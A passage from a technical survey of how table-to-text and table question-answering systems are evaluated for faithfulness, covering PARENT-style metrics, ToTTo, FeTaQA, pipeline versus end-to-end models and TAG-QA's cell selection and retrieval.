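PARENT's simple word matching also misses paraphrases, such as "married to" for a field named "spouse", and it gives full credit to an unsupported statement that matches the reference. Dhingra and colleagues considered such a match unlikely, because a system could hardly guess "Silkworm". That argument is less convincing for a model pretrained on Wikipedia, because the model may have seen the original sentence.

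### PARENT-T: leaving out the reference

*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removed the reference from the calculation, so a hallucination can no longer gain credit by matching the reference. In this version, PARENT-T, each sequence's credit is w(g), and recall is R(table) alone.

On Wikiperson, a dataset of longer biographies, a basic neural model scored 22.2 on BLEU and 44.6 on PARENT-T. An earlier system that copies facts from the table scored lower on BLEU, at 16.2, but higher on PARENT-T, at 54.2. Human raters ranked the two systems in the same order as PARENT-T, putting fact precision at 70.3% for the basic model and 76.3% for the copying system.

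When the output is compared with the table alone, however, ordinary words count as errors. In the Dahlquist example, everything in sentence B is true, but its single-word precision is only 0.76 because the table contains 16 of its 21 words and punctuation marks. The table lacks words such as "was" and "from". A bare list of the table's values would get a perfect score. Dhingra and colleagues included recall against the reference partly to penalize such output.

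### Counting names, places and dates

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, counted entities instead of word sequences. A standard program finds the people, places, dates and other entities in a text, and matching rules compare them with the table. For N texts,

Table record coverage = Σ pⱼ ÷ N

Hallucination ratio = Σ nⱼ ÷ (N × L)

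Here pⱼ is the share of the table's records that text j mentions, nⱼ is the number of entities in the text that match no record, and L is the average text length in words. The second measure is therefore the number of unmatched entities per word.

Three annotators checked the program's decisions on 400 texts. By majority vote, the program was correct on 95.2% of its coverage decisions and 93.7% of the entities it flagged as hallucinated. The annotators checked only flagged entities for hallucination, so the second figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations the program missed.

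Liu and colleagues then changed the Wikiperson training data and measured the effect on BART, the pretrained model from the runner's example. Sentences near the end of a reference were more likely to contain unsupported facts, so in one version they kept only the first sentence. In another, they also deleted the table records that this sentence didn't mention.

| Training data | Ratio in training | Ratio in output | Coverage in training | Coverage in output |
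|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full references | 0.096 | 0.099 | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| First sentence only | 0.060 | 0.043 | 67.7% | 75.4% |
| First sentence, unmentioned records deleted | 0.060 | 0.063 | 100% | 91.9% |

When trained on full references, BART wrote texts averaging 82 words with about eight unmatched entities each, nearly the same rate as in its training data. Training on shorter references reduced hallucination but taught the model to omit records. Deleting the records that the shorter references didn't mention restored most of the coverage but caused some extra hallucination.

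Choosing better examples avoided most of this trade-off. When BART trained on the 5% of examples with the fewest unmatched entities per word, its hallucination ratio was 0.018, compared with 0.094 for a random 5%, and coverage was about 99% for both. The selected examples also gave a higher PARENT score (59.3 versus 52.5) but a much lower BLEU score (11.8 versus 26.8), so anyone using BLEU alone would have judged the cleaner training set far worse.

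The study also tested a pipeline in which one model planned the order of the records and their division into sentences, and another wrote the text. In the best version, the writing model's training input also included the reference's unsupported entities, so the model didn't have to learn to invent them. Annotators marked 20.9% of the words as hallucinated in the end-to-end model's output, 15.3% with an ordinary plan, and 8.1% with the additional entities in training. The automatic ratio fell by a larger proportion, from 0.099 to 0.006. The new training method targeted the entities that this ratio counts, while the annotators also marked other unsupported words.

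### ToTTo: clean sentences and marked cells

*ToTTo* addressed both problems in the dataset itself. Its annotators deleted phrases the table didn't support and highlighted the cells that supported the rest. One original Wikipedia sentence was about a sprinter selected for the 1995 World Championships after winning a German under-23 title. The table didn't mention that title, so the annotator deleted it, then replaced "she" with the name Gabriele Becker. On average, deletion shortened the sentences from 26.6 words to 15.9.

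The result was about 120,000 training examples. The median table has 87 cells, of which annotators highlighted three. When three annotators worked on the same example, all three highlighted exactly the same cells 74% of the time, even though the choice is partly a matter of judgement.

A model for this task receives the highlighted cells, so content selection is already done. The best models received only those cells, with their row and column headings and the page and section titles. The BLEU score of one of these models fell from 43.9 to 26.8 when it was given the whole table, even though the same cells were marked.

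Human raters then judged 500 outputs from each of two versions of BERT-to-BERT, a pretrained Transformer. They rated human references in the same way.

| Text | Faithful | Highlighted cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| BERT-to-BERT, pretrained on books | 76.2% | 89.0% |
| BERT-to-BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia | 73.6% | 87.3% |

About a quarter of the models' sentences contained at least one unsupported statement, and the models left out more than a tenth of the highlighted cells. Noisy references and poor selection can't fully explain these errors, because this dataset had largely removed both. On WikiBio, Tian and colleagues had found 75.0% of BERT-to-BERT's sentences faithful, which also leaves about a quarter unfaithful. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the tables differ and an unsupported statement could be judged faithful on WikiBio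 if it matched a noisy reference.

Unfamiliar tables were part of the difficulty. For the version pretrained on Wikipedia, faithfulness was 81.1% on tables whose column headings had appeared together in training and 66.6% on the others. Restricting the input also removed information the model needed. In one reference, a motorcycle season had six grand prix races, a number found by counting the table's rows. The model wasn't given those rows and wrote "eight".

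### A correct value in the wrong place

In another *ToTTo* example, Western Province lost a 1939 rugby match to Transvaal by 17–6, but the model wrote that Western Province won 17–6.

Scores based on matching words are poor at catching such errors. The table below compares T5's answer about the runner, which gave his team's placing, with the same sentence giving his own placing instead. Each cell in the five printed rows counts as a separate value.

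| Score | "placed 73rd" | "placed 17th" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| PARENT precision | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| PARENT-T | same | same |
| Unmatched placings | 0 | 0 |

PARENT precision penalizes the error even less than BLEU does, because "17th" appears in the table and gets full credit as a single word. PARENT-T gives both answers the same score. The entity-based measures also count "17th" as correct, since it matches a cell exactly.

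Work on these scores mainly used tables about one person, which seldom have a second competitor to confuse with the first. A model can still put a value in the wrong role. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the table lists London as a physicist's birthplace and gives no place of death, but one model wrote that he "died in London".

The program that Wiseman and colleagues used for basketball reports could catch such errors because it extracted whole records, but it relied on every game having the same kinds of statistics. When Dhingra and colleagues trained a similar extractor on the more varied WikiBio tables, its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was only 35.1%.

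More recent evaluations often use human readers again. *FreshTab* (2025) asked annotators to highlight the incorrect words in each output. It also used a trained table-checking model and an LLM judge, a language model that grades the text. But BLEU remains standard on FeTaQA, the dataset with the runner's example. *From Table to Cell* (2026) reports BLEU there and adds a supplementary check by an LLM judge. In that check, the judge rated 81 answers (43.8%) correct that had BLEU scores below 0.05 because their wording differed from the reference.

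## 2021 and 2022: end-to-end models pull ahead on free-form table questions

Castro Ferreira and colleagues' pipelines had their largest BLEU lead over end-to-end networks on WebNLG subjects missing from the training data, but all of these systems were trained only on WebNLG's texts.

Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, tried the end-to-end approach again with T5. Before any training on WebNLG, T5 had been trained to fill gaps in a large collection of web text and to do tasks such as translation and summarisation. Kale and Rastogi wrote each set of facts as a string and briefly trained T5 to turn the strings into text.

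| System | Parameters | BLEU: seen | BLEU: unseen | BLEU: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer pipeline, not pretrained | – | 56.4 | 38.9 | 51.7 |
| T5-small | 60 million | 62.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 64.7 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 63.9 | 52.8 | 57.1 |

Model size made little difference on familiar subjects but a large difference on new ones, where T5-small only matched the pipeline. Human raters also compared T5-large with DualEnc, which uses one network to order the facts and another to write the text. On new subjects, they judged that 90% of T5-large's texts gave the same information as the references, compared with 66% of DualEnc's. Given the date of a ship's christening, DualEnc wrote that the ship "was inaugurated" that day, while T5 correctly wrote "christened".

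Neither of the older systems was pretrained, so these results show the value of pretraining more clearly than the value of writing in one step. WebNLG also requires no content selection.

### Questions that need several cells

Nan and colleagues compared the two designs on FeTaQA, a task that requires selection. It contains 10,330 questions, 2,003 of them in the test set. They took the answers from ToTTo, keeping only examples whose highlighted cells covered more than one row or column. The median example has six relevant cells, twice as many as in ToTTo, and a typical table has 12 rows and 5 columns.

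One question asks how destructive the German submarine U-60 was. Nan and colleagues print four rows of its table, shown here without the ships' nationalities (GRT, gross register tonnage, is a measure of a ship's size):

| Ship | Date | Tonnage (GRT) | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Kobe | 19 December 1939 | 4,373 | Sunk (mine) |
| Nils Gorthon | 13 August 1940 | 1,787 | Sunk |
| Volendam | 31 August 1940 | 15,434 | Damaged |
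| Ulva | 3 September 1940 | 1,401 | Sunk |

According to the reference, U-60 sank three ships totalling 7,561 GRT and damaged another of 15,434 GRT. No table cell contains the 7,561 total, so a system has to use the last column to identify the ships that sank and then add their tonnages of 4,373, 1,787 and 1,401.

### How the two systems worked

The pipeline used TAPAS to select cells. Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020) built TAPAS by extending BERT, a pretrained language model, with codes for the row and column of each word. They pretrained it on 6.2 million Wikipedia tables. Given a question, TAPAS estimates a probability for each cell and returns the cells above 0.5. In the original design, it first chooses one column and sets the probability of every cell outside that column to zero. This works for a question such as which wrestlers ranked in the bottom three, because all the names are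 in the same column.

Nan and colleagues trained TAPAS further on FeTaQA's relevant cells, then converted each cell it selected into a triple of a general table marker, the column heading and the value. The Volendam's tonnage would become (table context, Tonnage, 15,434). The page and table titles also became triples. A T5-large model wrote a sentence from these triples. It had learned to do so from DART, a dataset of triples and matching descriptions, and then from 8,000 ToTTo examples not in FeTaQA.

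The end-to-end system was a single T5 model trained directly on FeTaQA's questions and answers. Its input was the question followed by the linearised table.

Five people rated the answers to 100 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the shares of answers that scored 4 or 5.

| Text | Correct | Adequate | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 25.4% | 8.4% | 23.6% | 85.2% | 11.00 |
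| End-to-end (T5-large) | 54.8% | 48.4% | 50.4% | 94.6% | 30.54 |
| Reference | 92.4% | 90.6% | 95.6% | 95.0% | – |

The end-to-end model scored higher than the pipeline on every measure, although only about half its answers were faithful. The size of the writing model doesn't explain the result, because an end-to-end T5-small scored 21.60 on BLEU, almost twice the pipeline's score, with less than a tenth as many parameters as the pipeline's writing model.

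BLEU alone would be weak evidence here because it depends so much on wording. *From Table to Cell* reports an average BLEU score of about 9 out of 100 on a sample of 185 FeTaQA answers when its system's output was left as fragments, and 32.63 on the dataset when a language model rewrote the fragments as full sentences. But the FeTaQA pipeline already wrote fairly fluent sentences, and the human raters confirmed that its content was much worse.

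The end-to-end model received about twice as many high ratings as the pipeline for correctness and faithfulness, but nearly six times as many for adequacy. A pipeline that passes too few cells to its text generator would likely show this pattern.

### Three cells where six were needed

For facts that the writer can get only from the selected cells, the selector limits coverage:

Coverage ≤ relevant cells selected ÷ all relevant cells

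With three cells selected and six relevant, the limit would be 3/6, or 50%, even if every choice were right.

Most of the choices were wrong. Nan and colleagues report an overlap coefficient of 0.311, which is the number of cells shared by the selected and relevant sets, divided by the size of the smaller set. When the selector picks three cells and six are relevant, the smaller set is the selector's, so the calculation is

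Relevant cells selected ≈ 0.311 × 3 = 0.93

Coverage limit ≈ 0.93 ÷ 6 = 0.16

The writer therefore received about one of the six relevant cells, along with two irrelevant ones. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with a median. Using the average of eight relevant cells instead of the median gives a limit of 12%. Zhao and colleagues later found that their trained version of TAPAS recovered 24.2% of FeTaQA's relevant cells, which is higher but still low.

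The one-column rule may help explain why the selector returned so few cells, though Nan and colleagues do not say whether they kept it when they retrained TAPAS. Another FeTaQA question is whether the actor Joshua Jackson ever starred in *The Simpsons*. The answer gives the year (2000), the series, the character (Jesse Grass) and the episode. These facts fill four cells of one row, so a selector restricted to one column could select at most one of them, or 25%. If six relevant cells formed a block of three rows and two columns, it could select three.

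They also ran the pipeline with oracle cells, meaning that the writer received the annotators' relevant cells instead of the selector's choices.

| System | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, selected cells | 11.00 | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Pipeline, oracle cells | 31.63 | 0.91 | −0.23 |
| End-to-end (T5-large) | 30.54 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

When given the correct cells, the same text generator gained more than 20 BLEU points and slightly outscored the end-to-end model. Nan and colleagues also blamed the loss of relations between cells, but that loss can't explain much of the BLEU gap if the correct cells were converted into triples in the same way.

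Even with oracle cells, however, the pipeline stayed well behind the end-to-end model on BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to compare meaning. Its sentences may have contained the right words but connected them wrongly, an error that BLEU barely registers. The gap may also come from a difference in style across all the pipeline's texts, such as capitalisation, which the BLEU calculation ignored. Nobody rated the oracle answers by hand, so the experiment shows that cell selection limited the pipeline's word overlap with the references, but not how faithful its answers would have been with perfect selection.

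Oracle cells also give the writer information that no real system would have. Annotators marked them to match the reference, so they reveal which optional details the reference includes. In the runner's example, they would have indicated that "12 km" belonged in the answer.

### Why missing cells also lead to false statements

The submarine example suggests that missed cells can cause false statements as well as omissions, which may explain why the pipeline's faithfulness was less than half that of the end-to-end model. If the selector returned all four tonnages but nothing from the last column, the titles in the writer's input would identify the numbers as part of U-60's raiding history, but nothing would show that the Volendam survived. The writer could easily state that U-60 sank four ships totalling 22,995 GRT. Both numbers would be wrong, although every cell the writer received was correct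 and relevant.

The writer's training probably encouraged such guesses. In ToTTo, the highlighted cells normally support the whole reference, so the model learned to write a complete sentence from whatever cells it received and got little training in leaving something out when a necessary cell was missing. If it received only "Jesse Grass" for the question about Joshua Jackson, it would have to omit the name of the series or supply one from memory.

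Irrelevant cells cause further errors because the writer has also learned to express everything in its input. The triples, like the lists of cells behind MATE's answer about the runner, don't show which values share a row. With two tonnages and one "Damaged", for example, the triples would not show which ship was damaged.

Raters judged whether an answer was grounded in both the table and its highlighted region, so they may also have marked some true answers as unfaithful because the facts came from irrelevant rows. Nan and colleagues did not count each kind of error separately, so the 23.6% figure does not show how many of the pipeline's answers were false.

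### How fair the comparison was

The end-to-end model received the question as input, but the pipeline's text generator apparently did not. Nan and colleagues describe the generator's input as triples for the selected cells and titles, although one sentence in their paper says it would infer any calculations "from the question" as well as from the cells. The code could resolve this, but their repository provides only the end-to-end system and lists the pipeline as "To be released".

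A writer that doesn't see the question has to guess what the reader wants to know. The same cells about Joshua Jackson could answer a question about the series, the character or the year. The writer also can't use facts that appear in the question. In the runner's example, the question names the competition and the year, so an end-to-end model can repeat them even if it never finds them in the table.

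The end-to-end model was also trained on 7,326 FeTaQA examples, while the pipeline's writer had no FeTaQA training. This was probably a smaller handicap than it seems, because FeTaQA's answers are ToTTo sentences, some of them edited, and the writer had been trained on thousands of similar ones. The BLEU score with oracle cells also suggests that the writer could produce suitable sentences without the question or FeTaQA training, at least when it was given the right cells. The question would have been more useful when most of the cells were irrelevant.

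Zhao and colleagues later gave T5 the question together with the cells that TAPAS selected. This pipeline scored 14.50 BLEU, compared with 15.66 for T5 given the full table, so the gap was about one point instead of nearly 20. Including the question may have helped, but their end-to-end model also scored only about half as much as the T5-large in the original study. The smaller gap could therefore reflect a weaker end-to-end model as well as a better pipeline.

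The choice of tables favoured the end-to-end model. Nan and colleagues kept tables with 3 to 34 rows and 3 to 7 columns, so that a linearised table would fit within T5's usual limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). This excluded the long tables that an end-to-end model would have to cut short, where a selector should be most useful.

For these reasons, the FeTaQA results compare only two particular systems and do not show which design is better. They do show that a capable text generator cannot make up for a selector that misses most of the relevant cells. On the same dataset, later multi-stage systems scored higher than end-to-end ones. *TableMaster* (2025), which guides a language model through several stages, reports a BLEU score 16.2% higher than its own end-to-end baseline.

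### Which errors pretraining removed

The FeTaQA ratings show how often answers failed, but not which mistakes they contained. Yin and Wan (2022), in *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?*, had annotators mark individual errors in 1,600 texts. Five end-to-end models each wrote 80 texts for each of four datasets: WebNLG, WikiBio, ToTTo and a set of restaurant descriptions. Two of the models were Transformers without pretraining, one of which had a copy mechanism that let it take words directly from its input. The other three, T5-small, T5-base and BART-base, were pretrained.

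In one example, the input lists Round Rock as the largest city in Williamson County, Texas, and Georgetown as the county seat. A model wrote that Georgetown was the largest city. This counts as two errors under the annotation scheme because the sentence contradicts the input and the text never mentions the county seat.

Annotators also recorded the severity of each error, with a weight of 1 for minor, 3 for major and 7 for critical. For each type of error,

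Error score = 100 × Σ (severity weight × words in the error) ÷ total words

A major error of one word in a 20-word text therefore adds 15 points. An omission always counts as one word, however much is missing. The table gives the average error scores across the four datasets, and lower is better. The overall score is 100 minus the scores for all eight error types, three of which are language errors.

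| Model | Omission | Contradicts the input | Not in the input | Irrelevant detail from the input | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.4 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 70.0 |
| Transformer with copying | 6.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 75.8 |
| T5-small | 5.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 87.9 |
| T5-base | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| BART-base | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 90.5 |

Copying reduced omissions and both kinds of hallucination, but more than doubled the score for irrelevant detail. Yin and Wan call irrelevant detail "addition" and define it as unnecessary material taken from the source, which makes it different from hallucination. Most of the increase came from ToTTo, where the score for irrelevant detail rose from 4.4 to 11.0 while the score for omissions fell from 19.7 to 7.5. Yin and Wan suggest that a model tends to copy long stretches of its input and has trouble stopping. In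 an answer to a table question, this would add true but irrelevant facts.

The pretrained models had lower average scores than the plain Transformer for all four types of error. Content with no basis in the input almost disappeared, leaving mainly omissions and contradictions. Omission had the highest average score of any type, even though the formula counts each omission as a single word. On WikiBio, however, BART's omission score was 9.6, slightly worse than the plain Transformer's 8.8. That dataset doesn't specify which facts a text should include, so annotators had to decide what counted as a key point.

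Yin and Wan did not test any pipelines. Their results help explain why end-to-end models improved so much after 2019, but a pipeline built from the same pretrained models might have improved as well. Their annotators also replaced texts that confused them or received widely different scores, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

### A larger model with two examples

By late 2022, an end-to-end system no longer needed thousands of training examples. Chen (2022), in *Large Language Models are few(1)-shot Table Reasoners*, showed GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, one or two worked examples and then asked it to answer FeTaQA questions directly. With two examples it scored 27.02 on BLEU, below the 30.54 of the trained T5-large. Human judgements put it far ahead:

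| Model | Correct | Adequate | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on FeTaQA | 54.8% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3, shown examples | 84% | 78% | 90% |

The T5 figures come from Nan and colleagues, because Chen's table repeats the older systems' faithfulness figures in the adequacy column. The two evaluations are not strictly comparable. Chen's raters marked each of 100 answers pass or fail, while the earlier raters used a five-point scale. Still, the gap in faithfulness is about 40 percentage points, and the less faithful model had the higher BLEU score.

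GPT-3's answers were also more often faithful than adequate, so at least 12% were faithful but left out something the question asked for. Truncated input could explain some of these omissions. To save space, Chen gave GPT-3 only the first 22 rows and 8 columns of each table and the first 10 words of each cell, and an end-to-end model cannot report a value it never receives.

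## 2023: better cell selection, tested with the same writing model

The FeTaQA pipeline failed largely because its selector missed most of the relevant cells, so a better selector might have changed the result. Zhao and colleagues built one for TAG-QA, the pipeline that answered the runner question correctly. They also gave T5 different selections of cells from the same tables. Because the writing model stayed the same, this test shows the effect of selection more clearly than comparing complete systems does.

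### Three riders and a Spaniard

The paper's opening example is a table of results from the 1983 Manx Grand Prix, a motorcycle race on the Isle of Man. The question is who took the first three places in the newcomers' race. The version below omits the team column, which lists Yamaha for all three riders.

| Rank | Rider | Time | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Northern Ireland Robert Dunlop | 1:28.22.2 | 102.46 |
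| 2 | Scotland Steve Hislop | 1:29.24.8 | 101.27 |
| 3 | Wales Ian Lougher | 1:29.59.2 | 100.62 |

T5, given the whole table, named Hislop and Lougher with their correct speeds but left out the winner. The MATE pipeline named Dunlop and Hislop but left out Lougher. The TAPAS pipeline wrote that "the Spaniard" won in the first three places, then gave three correct times.

Zhao and colleagues say that TAPAS and MATE both selected the riders and missed the ranks. That could be true of MATE, but TAPAS's answer contains every value from the time column and none of the names. More likely, TAPAS selected the times and T5, given no rider's name, made one up, so the selector's omission led to a hallucination in the text.

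TAG-QA's answer has all three riders in the right order, but it describes the race as won by "Robert Dunlop from Scotland Steve Hislop", which could make Dunlop sound Scottish. In racing reports, "won by A from B" means that B came second. The table contains the word "Scotland" but not this idiom. The reference uses the same idiom, and it also gives Lougher's speed, 100.62, as the race speed, although Dunlop averaged 102.46.

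### How TAG-QA selects cells

TAG-QA first converts the table into a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each cell becomes a node, and each row gets an extra node as its header. Links join cells that share a row or column, and a question node links to every cell. Hislop's name therefore links directly to his own speed and to the other riders' names, but not to Dunlop's speed. A linearised table has no such links, so a model has to infer from word order which values belong together.

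BERT then turns the text of each cell into a list of numbers, and a graph attention network updates these numbers in three rounds. In each round, the update for cell t is

new h(t) = old h(t) + f(Σ α(s,t) × m(s,t))

Here h(t) is the cell's list of numbers, and m(s,t) is a message from node s that depends on the node's numbers and the type of link. The attention weight α(s,t) sets how much the message counts, and f is a small neural network. The sum covers the cell and all the nodes linked to it. Any two cells are at most two links apart, one along a row and one along a column, so three rounds are enough for every cell to affect every other.

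The network scores whole rows and columns instead of single cells. TAG-QA then passes on the cells where the top three rows cross the top three columns, nine at most. Zhao and colleagues chose this method because relevant cells tend to lie near each other, and because scoring cells one at a time found too few relevant ones.

A grid of three rows and three columns can hold every fact in the reference for the motorcycle race, but not for some other FeTaQA questions. The question about the submarine U-60 needs all four ships, so the grid would leave one out, and the answer would either give the wrong total or omit the damaged ship. The answer about Joshua Jackson's role in *The Simpsons* uses four cells of one row, and the grid can hold only three of them. If the selector fills the rest of the grid, it also gives the writing model six cells about his other roles.

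### More relevant cells, and more irrelevant ones

Zhao and colleagues measured each selector's precision (the share of its chosen cells that were relevant) and recall (the share of the relevant cells that it chose). FeTaQA has an average of eight relevant cells per question, so these percentages can be converted into rough numbers of cells:

Relevant cells found = 8 × recall

Cells passed on = relevant cells found ÷ precision

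| Selector | Precision | Recall | Cells passed on | Relevant | Irrelevant | Relevant cells missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 65.3% | 24.2% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| MATE | 56.9% | 22.2% | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| TAG-QA | 47.6% | 43.1% | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The estimate of three cells for TAPAS matches the number Nan and colleagues reported for their trained version. But about two of the three were relevant here, compared with about one in the original FeTaQA pipeline.

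More than half of the cells that TAG-QA passed to T5 were irrelevant, but it found nearly twice as many relevant cells as TAPAS did. Zhao and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off because relevant cells have a stronger effect on the answer. T5 also receives the question, so it can ignore an irrelevant cell, but it can't recover a missing one.

Extra cells are still a risk. In the runner's case, any three rows that include his race also include at least one other result, so T5 could still pick the wrong placing.

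### Changing only the cells

The next table shows T5's scores when given the question and one of five inputs. All scores are out of 100, and the PARENT column gives the combined score.

| Input with the question | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT | PARENT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE cells | 14.3 | 39.1 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 24.3 |
| TAPAS cells | 14.5 | 39.1 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
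| Full table | 15.7 | 38.9 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 26.2 |
| TAG-QA cells | 17.1 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 28.5 |
| Oracle cells | 21.8 | 53.4 | 26.4 | 30.6 | 41.5 |

T5 scored lower with cells from the weaker selectors, TAPAS and MATE, than with the full table. TAG-QA's cells raised the PARENT score by 2.1 points over the full table, about a sixth of the 12.6-point gain from the oracle cells, which represent perfect selection.

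PARENT precision was almost the same when T5 received the full table as when it received only the cells chosen by the two weak selectors, TAPAS and MATE. These selectors removed well over 90% of an average table, including nearly all the cells that could distract T5, but the answers still contained about as much unsupported text. Recall fell from 14.8 with the full table to about 12 with the selectors.

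Zhao and colleagues probably calculated these scores by comparing the answers with only the relevant cells, not the whole table. The recall part of PARENT-T ranged from 29% to 54% in these five tests, and an answer of about 19 words can't express that much of a table with about 80 cells. If they did use only the relevant cells, a true detail from elsewhere in the table counted as unsupported, and the oracle version of T5 received exactly the cells used for scoring. PARENT scores also barely change when a correct value is in the wrong place, so the experiment is better evidence of which facts T5 included than of whether it mixed up rows.

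### How much more a missing cell matters

Using the full table amounts to selecting every cell, which gives perfect recall but very low precision, because on average only 16.2% of a FeTaQA table's cells are relevant (median 10.7%). The usual F-score, which weights precision and recall equally, would therefore be at most about 28 for the full table, compared with 35 for TAPAS and 32 for MATE. T5 still wrote better answers from the full table, so this F-score is a poor guide to which input helps the writing model.

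Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA*, used a score that gives recall more weight:

F = (1 + α²) × precision × recall ÷ (α² × precision + recall)

An α of 1 gives the balanced score, but the paper uses 1.5. With that value, TAPAS's score falls to 30 and TAG-QA's is 44. The full table scores 39 if its precision is the mean, 16.2%, but only 28 if it is the median. Using the mean puts the three in the same order as T5's results.

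Guo and colleagues' TabTrim system generates several smaller versions of a table and keeps the ones that a trained model predicts will score highest. When they replaced the recall-weighted score with the balanced one, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.8% on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and from 61.2% to 58.3% on TableBench, a harder set. These tests require short exact answers, so they don't measure how often a full sentence omits something.

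They also kept the answering model fixed and changed its input, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The language model Qwen3-8B answered 52.2% of WikiTQ questions correctly from full tables and 78.1% from TabTrim's selections. On TableBench, its accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.2%. TabTrim's training data included SQUALL, a collection of WikiTQ questions with database queries added, which may explain part of the larger gain on WikiTQ. Table-R1, a model already trained to reason about tables, improved less on WikiTQ, from 77.5% to 84.9%.

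### Relevant cells that were not needed

Selection scores also depend on which cells annotators marked as relevant. In *TraceBack*, Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026) inspected 500 examples from FeTaQA and put the error rate of these labels at 55.3%, compared with 21.7% for ToTTo. They don't define the rate precisely, but they mainly object that the labels include cells the answer doesn't need.

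One question is which films Pooja Ramachandran played Cathy in. The answer includes two films and the fact that one is the Telugu version of the other. It needs five cells: two titles, two roles and one language. The annotators marked nine, including the year and title of *Pizza*, in which she played someone else. A selector that found exactly the five necessary cells would have a recall of 5/9, or 56%.

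Nan and colleagues had judged their own labels more favourably. In their check of 100 examples, 89.0% of the ratings for the correctness of the marked cells were 4 or 5 out of 5. The two assessments may differ because Anvekar and colleagues wanted the smallest set of cells that supports the answer. By that standard, the recall figures for TAPAS, MATE and TAG-QA are probably too low, and the oracle set includes some unnecessary cells.

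Anvekar and colleagues' selector reached 89.8% precision and 78.8% recall on relabelled FeTaQA examples. But its task is much easier than TAG-QA's, because it receives the finished answer and only has to find the cells it is based on.

### Where the 16 points came from

Zhao and colleagues report that TAG-QA outperformed T5 by 16% on BLEU and 12% on PARENT. These percentages are differences in points, and TAG-QA had two advantages over T5 besides better cell selection.

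TAG-QA also searches Wikipedia, using the question as its query. The search method, BM25, ranks passages higher if they contain more of the question's words. It gives rare words more weight and scores long passages lower for the same matches. Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5, then generates the answer. It processes the selected cells and the retrieved text separately, each with the question, and combines them only when generating the answer, whereas an ordinary T5 model processes everything as one string.

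The table adds these parts one at a time.

| System | BLEU | PARENT | PARENT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, full table | 15.66 | 18.01 | 26.17 |
| T5, TAG-QA cells | 17.08 | 20.10 | 28.45 |
| T5, TAG-QA cells and Wikipedia text | 28.01 | 26.20 | 25.64 |
| Complete TAG-QA, with Fusion-in-Decoder | 31.84 | 29.59 | 28.26 |

Better cells account for 1.4 points of the 16.2-point BLEU gain, Wikipedia text for 10.9, and Fusion-in-Decoder for 3.8. These shares depend on the order in which the changes are added, but better cells contribute even less when Wikipedia text is added first. With that text in both inputs, T5 scored only 0.41 points higher with TAG-QA's cells than with the full table.

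Zhao and colleagues also tested the system without retrieval. BLEU fell from 31.84 to 18.93, while PARENT-T fell only from 28.26 to 27.95. Retrieval therefore made the answers much more like the references, but not noticeably closer to the table.

Most surprisingly, T5 with Wikipedia text and no table scored 25.17 on BLEU, almost ten points more than T5 with the full table. It also scored higher than T5 with the oracle cells, which got 21.77.

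### References that came from Wikipedia

One possible explanation is that the search sometimes found the sentence that the reference answer was based on. FeTaQA's answers began as Wikipedia sentences collected for *ToTTo*, so a search of Wikipedia could return those sentences. Annotators wrote the questions to fit the answers, so many questions probably repeat words from them, and BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

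The motorcycle race fits this explanation. According to a Wikipedia sentence about the race, Dunlop won it from Hislop, with Lougher third, and the speed was 100.62 mph. TAG-QA's answer uses the same idiom and gives the same speed. But T5 could also have learned the idiom from other sports sentences in its training data and taken the speed from the table. Zhao and colleagues say they kept only the first sentence from the top search results, which may have excluded many of the original sentences. They don't report removing those sentences from the collection or counting how often the search returned them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

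An answer taken from Wikipedia may be useful to a reader, but a high score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well a system reads tables. The original Wikipedia sentences can also reintroduce unsupported facts, because ToTTo's annotators had deleted something from 85.3% of them.

The PARENT-T scores are consistent with this risk. Adding Wikipedia text lowered T5's score from 26.2 to 24.0 with the full table, and from 41.5 to 30.7 with the oracle cells. With the full table or TAG-QA's cells, PARENT-T recall rose slightly and precision fell by about four points. The answers therefore expressed about as much of the table as before, but a larger share of their words came from elsewhere. Some of those words may be harmless, since PARENT-T also counts ordinary connecting words as errors.

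UniLM, which read the full table without any Wikipedia text, scored 33.7 on PARENT-T, well above TAG-QA's 28.3. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to TAG-QA's use of outside information. But TAG-QA scored no higher when they tested it without retrieval, which contradicts their explanation.

### A weak end-to-end baseline

T5 scored 15.66 BLEU with the full table, about half the 30.54 that T5-large scored in the original FeTaQA study. Zhao and colleagues don't say which size of T5 they used, but it scored lower than even T5-small did in the FeTaQA study.

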